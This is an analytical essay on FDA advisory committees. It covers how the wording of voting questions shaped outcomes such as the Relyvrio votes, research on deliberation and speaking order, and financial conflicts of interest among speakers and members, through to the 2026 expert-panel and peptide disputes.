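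The legal standard does not set a number either. In a briefing document for the ALS drug discussed below, FDA (2022) cited its own draft guidance, which allows the required certainty to vary with the severity and rarity of a disease and the need for treatments. The guidance accepts a somewhat greater risk of approving an ineffective drug when the alternative is to delay an effective one, which is the trade-off between *C* and *O*.

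The FDA could instead ask each member for a probability and weigh the two errors itself. Experts would then judge the evidence, and officials who answer to the public would judge how much risk to accept. But patient and consumer representatives sit on panels partly to say how much risk is acceptable, and this arrangement would give them less to do.

### Relyvrio

In 2022 the FDA asked a committee two different questions about the same drug, five months apart. Amylyx had developed the drug, later sold as Relyvrio, to treat amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

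Its main trial, CENTAUR, had 137 patients. Over 24 weeks, patients on the drug declined 2.32 points less than those on placebo, on a scale of everyday function where 48 is normal (*p* = 0.034). All patients could then take the drug in an extension of the trial. Median survival was 4.8 months longer for those who had started on the drug than for those who had started on placebo. The FDA's reviewers called the trial promising but not persuasive enough on its own, and objected to how the main analysis handled deaths.

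| | 30 March 2022 | 7 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What members had to decide | Whether the data "establish a conclusion" that the drug is effective in ALS | Whether the evidence of effectiveness is "sufficient to support approval" |
| Evidence named in the question | CENTAUR and its extension | The evidence from March and the new information |
| Other factors members could consider | None stated | The unmet need, the seriousness of ALS and the status of a larger trial |
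| Vote | 4 yes, 6 no | 7 yes, 2 no |

The March question was about a fact, while the September question was about whether the evidence justified an action, and it listed reasons for accepting more doubt.

Amylyx had submitted new information between the meetings, but no new data from CENTAUR or its extension. One analysis estimated how long the placebo patients would have lived if they had never switched to the drug, and put the survival benefit at 9.7 months. Another compared treated patients with predictions from European patient records and put it at 9.9 months. FDA objected that the company had planned neither analysis in advance, and that the first relied on assumptions nobody could test. Amylyx also submitted biological measurements from an Alzheimer's trial, which several members found unhelpful.

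According to the FDA transcript, Dean Follmann, who had voted yes in March, liked the first analysis but agreed with the agency that it did not make the benefit more certain. A larger possible benefit raises *O*, the loss from refusing a good drug, without raising *p*. So it could reasonably change a member's answer to the September question, but it was a weak reason to change an answer to the March question.

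*C* also changed. A larger trial called PHOENIX, with about 600 patients, was due to finish in late 2023 or early 2024, and Amylyx promised at the September meeting to withdraw the drug if it failed. A wrong approval would then last only a year or two. Liana Apostolova, who switched from no to yes, said during the discussion that she was reassured because the FDA could withdraw an approval and the side effects were not seriously harmful. A speaker at the public hearing thought a voluntary withdrawal was unlikely and warned that approval would make it harder to run placebo-controlled trials of other ALS drugs, a harm that members could easily overlook.

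The members disagreed about what they were deciding. Bryan Traynor wanted to consider the drug's price and the other trials that approval might displace. Caleb Alexander replied that the "real question" was whether there was substantial evidence of effectiveness, a phrase the voting question did not use. The FDA told members to disregard the price.

Members' explanations in FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2022) suggest that the two sides applied different tests. Both members who voted no said the evidence did not meet the legal standard. Several who voted yes cited the seriousness of the disease, the lack of treatments and the testimony of patients and their families.

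It is hard to say how many votes the new wording changed. The Hospitalist reported that two members who had voted no in March did so again, and theirs were the only no votes in September. Since only four members had voted yes in March, at least three of September's seven yes votes came from people who had changed their minds or had not voted the first time. The ALS Association said that several members credited both the new evidence and a question that better reflected the reality of ALS. The association was not neutral, since it had funded early work on the drug and stood to receive up to 150% of its grant back. Managed Healthcare Executive (2022) also reported that members who switched gave several reasons, including the new analyses and the need for treatments.

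The FDA could have learned more by asking the March question again in September, alongside the new one. A different answer to the March question would have reflected new information or changes in who attended, while any gap between the two September votes would have reflected the wording.

The FDA approved Relyvrio later that month. In March 2024 Amylyx announced that PHOENIX had found no significant benefit over placebo, and in April it said it would take the drug off the market, as it had promised. The result supports the six members who said in March 2022 that the data did not establish that the drug worked, but some members who voted yes in September may still have reasoned well. If a member thought a wrong approval was only a quarter as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold for voting yes was 20%, so 30% confidence that the drug worked would have justified a yes.

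### Three votes in 2026

News reports usually treat a committee's vote as a verdict on approval, whatever the FDA asked. When the cancer committee voted 6–3 against camizestrant in April, the FDA had asked whether switching patients to the drug early had shown a clinically meaningful benefit, according to McKenzie. A member could answer no and still favour accelerated approval with further studies, which the FDA later granted. Most of the six probably did oppose approval, but the FDA's decision conflicts with their answer to the question less than the headlines suggest.

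The question behind the 10–3 vote for RP1, the melanoma treatment, combined two issues. BioSpace reported that members had to say whether the main trial was "evaluable and clinically meaningful". A member who thought the results interpretable but unimportant, or important if true but impossible to interpret, would have had to vote no. Diane Aronson, a patient representative, said she voted no because the method of measuring tumours had confused the results, so she seems to have objected to the first half of the question. Jorge Garcia, a cancer specialist who voted yes, called the trial's endpoint "very imperfect". Two separate votes would have shown the FDA whether the committee disagreed with its reviewers about the quality of the data or only about its importance.

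Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, described the 9–3 vote on deramiocel as a vote against recommending the therapy, but did not report the question the committee was asked. The count alone does not show whether the nine thought that deramiocel did not work, that Capricor had not proved that it worked, or that the FDA should refuse it. The members' comments about the choice of statistical method suggest the second. If so, a better trial might change their minds.

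### The FDA's drafting rules and the evidence on wording

In its 2008 guidance, FDA recommends that a voting question have few qualifiers, not be leading, and contain no double or triple negatives. The chair or an official should answer questions about its meaning before the vote, and nobody should discuss it while members are voting. If the wording is unclear, the committee can vote again on a new version. The briefing materials should include the questions where possible. The chair can also propose a question after checking with officials, which could have let the aducanumab panel vote on whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients.

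The guidance covers clarity, but it does not tell staff to say how confident members should be or to separate questions of fact from questions about approval. The September question on Relyvrio had several qualifiers, and two of them, the unmet need and the seriousness of ALS, clearly favoured approval. A critic could fairly call the question leading, but the FDA is allowed to consider both factors, and leaving them out would have hidden part of the basis for its decision. A more balanced version could also have reminded members of the harm a wrong approval could do.

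There is little statistical evidence on wording. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the study of the 2007 voting change, recorded whether each of its 1,091 questions was positive ("Has the company demonstrated safety?") or negative ("Does this application raise concerns about safety?"). The odds of a unanimous vote were about 2.5 times as high for positive questions as for negative ones. A difference of that size would raise a 30% chance of unanimity to about 52%. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no difference to about 6.5 times the odds. Unanimity had no clear association with whether the question was about approval, effectiveness or safety.

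Even a precise estimate would not show that positive wording makes members vote yes, because a unanimous vote can be for or against. The researchers included wording only to adjust their main comparison, and FDA staff may write negative questions when they already have doubts about a product. In that case, a difficult application could explain both the wording and the split vote.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of wording on real FDA panels. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of each panel a different version of the question. To have a good chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 65% in the share of yes votes, they would need about 330 votes, or 30 panels of eleven members. The FDA might reasonably refuse to split its official votes, but it could run the test as a practice ballot before the real one.

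### Discussion without a vote

Harpreet Singh, the former FDA cancer official, thought the camizestrant meeting would have worked better as a "more conceptual discussion". Members could have talked about how to test the strategy of switching drugs early, which other companies may want to use. The FDA already tends not to hold votes at meetings about trial design. Without a vote, members can say how confident they are and attach conditions, and a badly worded question does less damage.

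Others want to keep the vote because it makes the agency accountable. Industry representatives and a public interest group made this argument at an FDA listening session in June 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees*. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) proposed a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product. A transcript provides some accountability even without a vote. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the transcript is often the public record people can turn to when they think the FDA got a decision wrong.

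A committee's discussion can give a false impression of what its members want. Gulfo and colleagues observed that panels spend most of the day looking for faults in an application, and that the harshest critics often turn out to be its strongest supporters in the vote. An official who had only a transcript of the discussion, and no vote, could mistake their criticism for opposition.

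## What transcripts show about the discussion

The FDA publishes verbatim transcripts of committee meetings, which show who spoke, in what order and for how long, and how members explained their votes. With dozens or hundreds of transcripts, researchers can test whether members who raise the same topics also vote the same way, or whether it matters who speaks first. They cannot tell what members privately believed, because a member who decided after reading the briefing documents may sound like one whom the discussion persuaded.

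### Members who talk alike tend to vote alike

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, Broniatowski (2010) studied 37 meetings of the FDA panel on heart and circulation devices. His software groups words that tend to occur together into topics. For example, "endpoint", "sample" and "significance" might form one topic, and "artery", "catheter" and "bleeding" another. It then describes each speaker as a mixture of topics.

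To see which speakers had interests in common, Broniatowski compared their mixtures. If you pick one word at random from each of two speakers, the chance that both words belong to the same topic is

Σ P(topic | speaker 1) × P(topic | speaker 2), added up over all topics

For a meeting in April 2004 he used 28 topics. Two speakers with no particular interest in common would score about 1/28, or 3.6%, while two who each spent half their words on the same topic would score at least 25%. He counted a score clearly above the background level as a link. The software sorts words into topics somewhat differently on each run, so he averaged 200 versions of a meeting's network and called a link strong if it appeared in more than half of them. Broniatowski and Magee published work on such networks the same year in *Analysis of Social Dynamics on FDA Panels* (2010).

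Members from the same medical specialty tended to use similar language, and members who used similar language tended to vote the same way. At meetings where language followed specialty more closely, votes did too. At the March 2002 meeting, the groups that later voted together had largely formed by lunchtime. In January 2005, several members spent the late morning discussing the trial's statistics while five of the six surgeons said nothing. After lunch, the surgeons joined in and seemed to line up in favour of the device.

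Broniatowski's explanation is that training affects how people interpret data. That fits the Vioxx meeting, where rheumatologists and cardiologists gave different weight to pain and heart attacks. But surgeons will talk about surgery whatever they think of a device, so similar language alone is weak evidence of similar reasoning. The connection between language and votes is more interesting, although members of a specialty may have agreed before anyone spoke.

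Members' specialties were unrelated to their votes at one meeting in June 1998, and Broniatowski found preliminary signs that specialty had less influence when the trial data were ambiguous. He suggests that members may set aside the habits of their specialty when they work on a hard problem for a long time. Members might also rely on their personal values when the data are unclear. All 37 meetings were about one kind of device, so the pattern might not hold for a panel on cancer drugs or vaccines.

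### Late speakers dissent more often

In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* (2013), Broniatowski and Christopher Magee, his thesis supervisor, looked at the same panel's split votes on approval between 1997 and 2005. Seating determined the order in which members spoke and voted. Those who spoke later were more often in the minority, and the pattern was statistically significant (P < 0.001).

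The panel voted simultaneously at some of these meetings, years before the FDA made this its general practice. Late speakers were more often in the minority under both procedures, though the evidence was stronger for sequential votes (P = 0.0058) than for simultaneous ones (P = 0.045). A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but even a small effect can have a low P value.

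When this panel voted sequentially, members who voted later were more often in the minority (P = 0.018). Under simple herding, the dissenters should mostly be people who voted early, because someone who copies earlier votes joins the majority. In the earlier example of eleven members voting in turn, nobody dissents once the copying has begun. The study left out unanimous votes, but that cannot have created the pattern, because a unanimous vote has no dissenters.

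Some late voters may still have copied their colleagues. Newham and Midjord estimated that copying changed only about 9% of sequential votes on drug committees, and a larger effect of speaking order could easily hide an effect that small.

Broniatowski's thesis suggests framing as one reason speaking order might matter. Early speakers influence which topics the panel discusses, and later speakers find it harder to interest the others in a different one. Members in the minority were also more likely to have no outgoing links in his networks, which suggests that colleagues did not take up their topics. However, late speakers have fewer people left to respond to them, so some would look isolated whatever they said.

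Who sat in each seat may matter more than the seat's place in the speaking order. If staff tended to put temporary members or non-surgeons at the far end of the table, a difference between types of member would look like an effect of speaking order. RAPS (2013) suggested that the FDA might randomise the order. As Broniatowski pointed out, somebody would still have to speak first. But the advantage would not keep going to the same people, and the FDA could measure how large it was.

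Members outside the majority also talk more. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted 658,954 words spoken by voting members at 49 meetings of 11 device panels between 2011 and 2016. The average member spoke about 1,250 words. Each extra 100 words was associated with about 4% higher odds of not voting with the majority, and 1,000 extra words with 45% higher odds. Talking probably doesn't cause the dissent, because someone who disagrees with the room has more to explain. The group outside the majority also includes members who abstained, who may have asked more questions because they were undecided.

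Statisticians spoke more than physicians. They made up 16% of the members at unanimous meetings but only 11% at divided ones. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues concluded that statisticians bring about consensus, but this difference doesn't establish that, because the FDA decides how many statisticians to invite and may invite more for some kinds of application.

### A model of when to stop asking questions

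Canen and Iaryczower tried to estimate how often committees make the right recommendation, using 803 voting questions from 361 meetings between 2007 and 2020. They first had to turn what people said at the meetings into evidence for or against a product.

Canen and Iaryczower used committee members' explanations of their votes to identify words and two-word phrases associated with voting yes or no. They divided what the company, the FDA and invited experts told the committee into blocks of 300 terms, and scored each block by how strongly its wording was associated with a yes vote. Answers to members' questions tended to be more informative than prepared presentations, and less favourable to approval.

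In the model, a product either deserves approval or does not. Blocks about good products have an average score of μ_A, blocks about bad ones have a lower average of μ_B, and both have the same spread, ρ. When members hear a block with score *s*, the log-odds they give to the product being good change by

[(μ_A − μ_B) / ρ²] × [*s* − (μ_A + μ_B)/2]

For the cancer committee, μ_A is about 0.53, μ_B is 0.23 and ρ is 0.47. A member who was 50% sure becomes 64% sure after a block that scores 0.8, and 44% sure after one that scores 0.2. The second block lowers the member's confidence even though its wording is mildly favourable, because presenters usually sound more positive than that about a good product.

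After each block, members can vote or ask for more. Another answer might correct a mistake, but it takes time, and a member who likes the way the vote is heading risks new information changing a colleague's mind. When the discussion ends, each member votes yes if their belief is above their own threshold, and a majority decides. In simulations, it made little difference whether a simple majority could end the discussion or nearly everyone had to be ready, because members usually had similar thresholds for any one product.

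Canen and Iaryczower estimated that the chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. The cancer and device committees were more likely to approve a bad product than to reject a good one. The antimicrobial and endocrine committees approved nearly all good products but rarely stopped bad ones, while the heart and kidney committee did the reverse. In their model, the weakest committees' low scores were due almost entirely to members' thresholds rather than to poor information.

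These percentages depend on what the model counts as correct. Canen and Iaryczower inferred which products were good from the scores, by sorting questions into two groups according to how favourable the presenters' language was. They did not use later trials, withdrawals or safety warnings. For the endocrine committee, they estimate that only about 10% of the questions concerned products that deserved approval, with a standard error of 32 percentage points. The committee voted in favour on 71% of all the questions. If the true share of deserving products is higher than 10%, a committee that looks poor on this estimate could look quite good.

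The model also assumes that members have no private information and that every block is new evidence, although real presenters repeat themselves. The cancer committee heard an average of 58 blocks per meeting. Under the model, that many would typically move members who began undecided about a good product to odds of more than 100,000 to one in its favour, and few experts are ever that sure about a new drug. In the researchers' check on their measure, a rise in belief of that size was associated with only a 4 to 6 percentage point higher chance that a member would vote yes. The measure captures something real, but it is too crude for ranking committees by accuracy. The value of asking questions is easier to believe, because the answers differed from the prepared presentations even before the model was applied.

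### Who pays the public speakers

Members also hear from the public. At device panels, speakers from the public typically get 5 to 10 minutes each, while the company and the FDA get 60 to 90, according to *Regulatory scripting* (White, Leiter and colleagues, 2023).

Three studies have used transcripts to count how many speakers have financial ties to industry. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviews the two older studies, by Abola and Prasad and by McCoy and colleagues. The third, by Leah Rand and colleagues, appeared in November 2025 and is much larger, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*.

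| Study | Meetings | Testimony | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abola and Prasad | 28 on cancer drugs, 2009–2014 | 103 speakers | 30% disclosed a tie, and another 2% had one they did not disclose |
| McCoy and colleagues | 15 on anaesthetics and painkillers, 2009–2017 | 112 appearances | 20% disclosed a tie, rising to 25% with undisclosed ties that predated the meeting |
| Rand and colleagues | 161 on new drugs or new uses, 2015–2023 | 1,481 testimonies | 43% disclosed a tie |

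The shares do not show that ties have become more common, because the studies cover different committees and groups of speakers. They are probably also too low, because disclosure is voluntary. McCoy and colleagues found that in another 13% of appearances, the speaker's organisation had received company money at an unknown date.

Many of the ties are modest. PharmaVoice reported that travel and lodging made up more than a third of the ties in the largest study. A seriously ill patient may be unable to attend without that help, and a plane ticket is unlikely to change what they think of a drug that worked for them. Selection is probably the larger problem, because a company has an incentive to bring patients who did well in its trial rather than those who dropped out.

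In the study by Rand and colleagues, 82% of speakers supported approval, and support was especially common among those with a conflict of interest or personal experience of the drug, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings*. McCoy and colleagues found that speakers who disclosed a tie had about six times the odds of supporting approval. If 60% of the other speakers were in favour, about 90% of those with ties would be. However, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.3 to 29, so the true gap could be much smaller.

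The public is less supportive when a product is already in use. White and colleagues studied 19 meetings about the safety of implants such as surgical mesh and metal hips. Patients and their advocates were among the speakers most likely to demand recalls or other strict measures. Patients had less time to speak than researchers, companies and FDA staff, and panel members asked them fewer questions.

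### Does testimony change votes?

3D Communications' *Do Public Hearing Participants Influence Outcomes of FDA Advisory Committee Meetings?* compared hearings and votes on new drugs and devices from 2007 to 2014. The odds of a vote for approval were 11.3 times as high after a mostly positive hearing as after a mostly negative one. But a drug that clearly works will bring grateful patients to the hearing and also win votes, so this gap could exist even if every committee member ignored the hearing.

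Members rarely engage directly with public speakers. In the 49 device meetings that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied, members spoke to public speakers at only ten, and to patients at only two. Those exchanges made up about 1% of the words members spoke. Testimony can still affect members who don't ask about it, and several members who voted for the ALS drug Relyvrio said afterwards that they had considered what patients told them.

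The FDA could test this by asking members for a private practice vote just before the hearing and another just after it. Changes between the two votes would be much better evidence than comparing different meetings, but they would not settle whether members ought to change their minds. There is no regulatory or ethical guidance on what part patient testimony should play in a vote, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Ethics and Effects of Individual Patient Testimonies in Public Health Decision Making*. Without breaking any rule, one member can treat a patient's recovery as a reason to approve a drug while another disregards it as an anecdote.

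## Who sits on the panel: financial ties and the choice of members

Speakers at a public hearing do not have to disclose who paid for their flights, but voting members must disclose their financial interests to the FDA before the meeting. The agency then decides whether they may take part. These rules restrict members' financial interests but leave officials largely free to choose the members, and that freedom caused the bigger disputes of 2025 and 2026.

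### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about investments, jobs, grants and consulting work connected with the topic, including those of a spouse or dependent child. According to GAO's March 2026 audit, FDA staff then look for two kinds of problem. A member has a financial conflict if the meeting could affect their finances or those of close family. Another tie, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, is an "appearance issue" if it might make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality.

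A member with either problem normally stays away from the meeting, which counts as a recusal. For a financial conflict, the FDA can instead grant a waiver if it judges that its need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict, or that the interest is too small to matter. It must then publish the size and nature of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

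For an appearance issue, the FDA can grant an "appearance authorisation". Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the agency issues these at 27% of meetings. It does not publish them because, officials say, federal ethics rules generally forbid it. People following a meeting can therefore look up a member's waiver for shares in a rival company, but not an authorisation for a looser tie.

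Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, after the Vioxx dispute, and tightened the cap each year until 2012. GAO reports that the cap fell from 95% to 75%, while the blog Policy & Medicine reports a limit of 13% of participants. GAO's figures are probably percentages of the FDA's earlier waiver rate, since a cap of 95% of all participants would have restricted almost nothing. The FDA also lowered the largest financial interest eligible for a waiver from $100,000 to $50,000.

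Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012, but they stayed rare. From 2015 to 2024, the yearly share of participants with a waiver ranged from zero to almost 4%.

### What the 2026 audit found

GAO looked most closely at the two opioid committees, which held 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. Conflict checks led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorisations. The waiver, for the January 2025 meeting on SI-6603, the injection for leg pain, went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA considered the stock a small part of the member's investments.

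Between June 2018 and September 2024, the cancer committee's 673 invitations led to 57 recusals and 24 waivers for conflicts of interest. Recusals were almost three times as common as on the opioid committees, perhaps because many cancer specialists work on company trials.

Few recusals could mean that members have few conflicts, that staff avoid inviting people they expect to disqualify, or that the checks miss conflicts. GAO worked mainly from public records and the FDA's annual reports, so it could not tell which. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

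GAO mainly criticized the FDA's secrecy about how it reviews members' financial interests. Until 2019 the FDA published a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and could still take part. It withdrew the document to update it and had not replaced it by March 2026. A 2012 law also requires the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews interests that fall short of a disqualifying conflict, but more than 13 years later it had not done so. The FDA's parent department agreed with GAO that the agency should set a timetable and publish its current method in the meantime.

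### Do members with ties vote differently?

Peter Lurie, then working for the advocacy group Public Citizen, and his colleagues published one of the first large studies of members' financial ties, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006). They identified the ties from statements that FDA staff read aloud at 221 drug meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had a tie, but only about 1% of members were recused.

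The comparison of votes covered only a few dozen meetings, because many votes were unanimous and many panels had no members with financial ties. Members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely as colleagues without ties to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would too.

Members with ties to a competitor, such as consulting work, were 1.20 times as likely to support a new drug, though they might be expected to oppose it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings provided data on them. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. The FDA may also have screened out the most serious ties to sponsors before the meeting.

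In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, studied a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column below converts her odds ratios into percentages, assuming that 60% of members without ties vote yes.

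| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Yes votes if 60% of members without ties vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times (P = 0.48) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times (P = 0.03) | 69% |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times (P = 0.005) | 88% |

Someone who works for many companies may depend less on each one, which would explain why only exclusive ties had a clear association with yes votes. But the P values imply wide margins of error, and the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. The result for advisory boards is harder to dismiss, although companies may also choose advisers who already like their drugs.

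Other researchers found a weaker link between financial ties and votes. *An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (Golec, Cooper and Choi, 2013) covers 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012. Experts with ties voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without them 62.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study came from the Searle Civil Justice Institute, whose board of overseers included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline.

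A later version, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), found that members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval when ties were defined by the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely to when a broader measure was used. Expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than financial ties did. The negative result may arise because the broader measure picks up busy specialists who know a field well enough to be hard to impress.

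None of these studies can fully separate the effect of a financial tie from the effect of being the kind of expert a company wants to hire.

Removing the votes of members with financial ties rarely changes a result. Lurie and colleagues found no meeting where doing so would have reversed the majority. Golec, Cooper and Choi, whose sample covered 416 drugs, found five recommendations that would have changed, in no consistent direction. In four of the five, the vote was evenly split in either the original or the new count. Like the recount of the 2005 votes on Vioxx and Bextra, these recounts leave out any influence that members with financial ties had on their colleagues.

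### What exclusion costs

The main argument against strict rules is that the people who know most about a drug often have ties to its maker or its competitors. Companies want leading researchers to run their trials, and researchers need companies' drugs and money for their studies. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who has served on an FDA panel, thought a member with experience was probably better than "a bunch of unconflicted high school students".

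In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Fanny Camara and Margaret Kyle tried to measure members' skill and bias separately. A member who favours industry will vote yes more often on all drugs, good or bad, while a more skilled member will vote yes more often on good drugs and less often on bad ones. Camara and Kyle combined voting records with members' publications, grants and disclosures. They found that members with financial ties were more likely to vote yes but also more skilled, and that removing the ties would have only a small effect on their votes. Like the other models of committee voting, theirs has to infer which drugs deserved approval, which makes its estimates of skill less certain.

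A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to weigh skill against bias. Two panels each have eleven members who vote independently. Members of the first have no financial ties, while members of the second have ties and know the field better but lean towards approval.

| | Panel without ties | Panel with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a member votes yes on a good drug | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that a member votes yes on a bad drug | 30% | 35% |
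| Chance that the majority supports a good drug | 92% | Over 99% |
| Chance that the majority supports a bad drug | 8% | 15% |

If good and bad drugs are equally common, each panel is wrong about 8% of the time. The panel with ties almost never turns down a good drug, but it recommends nearly twice as many bad ones as the other panel. Which panel is better depends on whether recommending a bad drug is worse than turning down a good one.

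Cooper and Golec found that after the 2007 limits on waivers, members' expertise fell and, unexpectedly, voting for approval rose. If they are right, excluding people with ties made the panels both less expert and more lenient. However, Newham and Midjord found that the share of yes votes fell after simultaneous voting began, the same summer as the waiver limits. The two studies use different samples and methods, and neither team could easily separate the effects of the two reforms.

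It is also unclear how scarce experts without ties are. In Lurie and colleagues' data, the share of appearances with a disclosed tie ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, and was 20% or less on seven of the 16 committees. Some fields evidently have enough experts without ties, but a rule on ties that works for reproductive health could leave another panel short of specialists.

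The FDA can also invite an expert with financial ties to speak and answer questions but not vote. The opioid meetings in GAO's audit had 22 guest speakers, and 15 of them made statements about their financial interests. This lets the panel draw on the expert's knowledge, though a persuasive guest can still influence the voting members. The FDA does not need a formal waiver for a guest speaker and has not published how it judges their conflicts.

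### Payments after the vote and ties through charities

The FDA asks members about their current and recent financial interests. They must disclose a prospective employer, but not payments they expect to receive. For *Hidden Conflicts?* (Science, 2018), the journalist Charles Piller used a federal database to look up what companies paid 107 doctors from 2013 to 2016. These doctors had voted on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014.

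Forty of the doctors received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven more than $1 million. A member who expects such money has a reason to stay on good terms with companies, even if nobody has promised anything.

The totals exaggerate personal gain because they include research funding. Halperin voted on the blood thinner Brilinta in 2010, and its maker, AstraZeneca, later reported nearly $2 million in research payments connected with him. He said the money went to Duke University for a trial whose data monitoring committee he chaired. Prominent specialists would also attract industry money without serving on a panel. A fairer test would compare panel members with similar doctors who never served, or members who voted yes with those who voted no.

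Piller also found ties from before the meetings. Of the 17 doctors who later received the most money, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors in journal articles published around the time they served, and five of the 11 had also received money from a drug's maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties or issued waivers for them. The agency would not discuss individual cases, so outsiders could not tell whether the members had failed to report the ties or the FDA had known about them and decided that they did not matter.

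Patient and consumer representatives more often have ties through charities. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from a drug company that year. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted an organisation as unfunded if they could not identify its donors.

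They did not study votes, and a charity's donor may have no influence on a volunteer who sits on its board. Golec, Cooper and Choi did study votes, and found that patient representatives with financial conflicts of their own voted for approval 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those without. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Industry representatives and "expert panels"

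In April 2025, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, restricted industry membership of advisory committees, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. The change could not alter any vote count because industry representatives do not vote. Federal law still requires an industry representative on committees that review new drugs.

The same year, the FDA began holding "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone therapy for menopause. It held five in 2025, according to GAO. The FDA describes the panels as independent scientists who review the latest evidence and explore safer alternatives. Public Citizen (2025) objected that the agency's leaders hand-picked the members with too little attention to conflicts of interest and the range of expertise.

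*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) describes a legal objection by Joseph Daval, who led the 2023 study of votes and decisions, and Aaron Kesselheim, who had resigned from the aducanumab panel. Unlike committee members, the new panelists appeared only once, were not screened for conflicts beforehand, and gave short individual talks instead of discussing questions from the agency.

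At the July 2025 panel on hormone therapy, for example, nobody asked the speakers to deliberate together or make a joint recommendation. In November the FDA asked companies to remove the boxed warnings from these products, and Makary said the decision was "based on" the panel. The evidence may have supported removing the warnings, but the panel gave the FDA little chance to hear a view it did not expect.

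The legal dispute is over what counts as a group. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its openness rules apply to people whom an agency asks for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". FDA officials say the Act does not cover the expert panels, and the agency says on its website that individual experts, rather than the panel, may offer recommendations.

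Daval and Kesselheim call this a loophole and think a court might reject it, because the FDA uses the panels to lend its decisions the authority of a real committee. Kanter told Craven that FDA-watchers generally thought the panels were probably unlawful, but that nobody was likely to gain enough from a lawsuit to bring one. Even a successful lawsuit might only force the FDA to screen members and publish documents, and the agency could still choose people whose views it already knew.

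### The peptide votes of July 2026

On 23 and 24 July 2026 the dispute reached a regular advisory committee. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises the FDA on which ingredients pharmacies may use to make custom medicines for individual patients. It had to consider seven peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Some peptides, such as insulin, are approved drugs, but these seven were not. Wellness influencers promote many unapproved peptides for healing and longevity. The FDA's scientists advised against all seven because there was too little evidence that they were safe or effective.

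Howard (2026), in *The future of peptides in the US is about to become clearer*, reported these votes on whether to allow them:

| Peptide | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157, KPV and TB-500 (separate votes) | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| MOTS-c | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Epitalon | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Semax | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Emideltide | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had called himself a "big fan" of peptides and promised to ease the restrictions. Before the meeting, his office nominated eight new members for the committee, six of whom had sold peptide products, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026). All six voted for BPC-157. The only other yes votes came from a compounding pharmacist and a pharmacy executive, so without the six sellers the result would have been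 6–2 against.

FDA regulations let the health secretary appoint committee members directly, so the nominations were not improper in themselves. Kennedy's department said every member had gone through the usual ethics review and it had dropped candidates who could not meet the requirements. But the FDA has not published its method for deciding who has a conflict of interest, so outsiders cannot easily tell why selling peptides did not disqualify someone from voting on them.

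Kennedy argued that the 2023 restrictions had pushed people to buy from unregulated sellers, and that regulated pharmacies would be safer. His concern is reasonable, since people were already buying the products online. But FDA officials told the panel that state boards are the main overseers of these pharmacies and that the agency has no authority over the boards.

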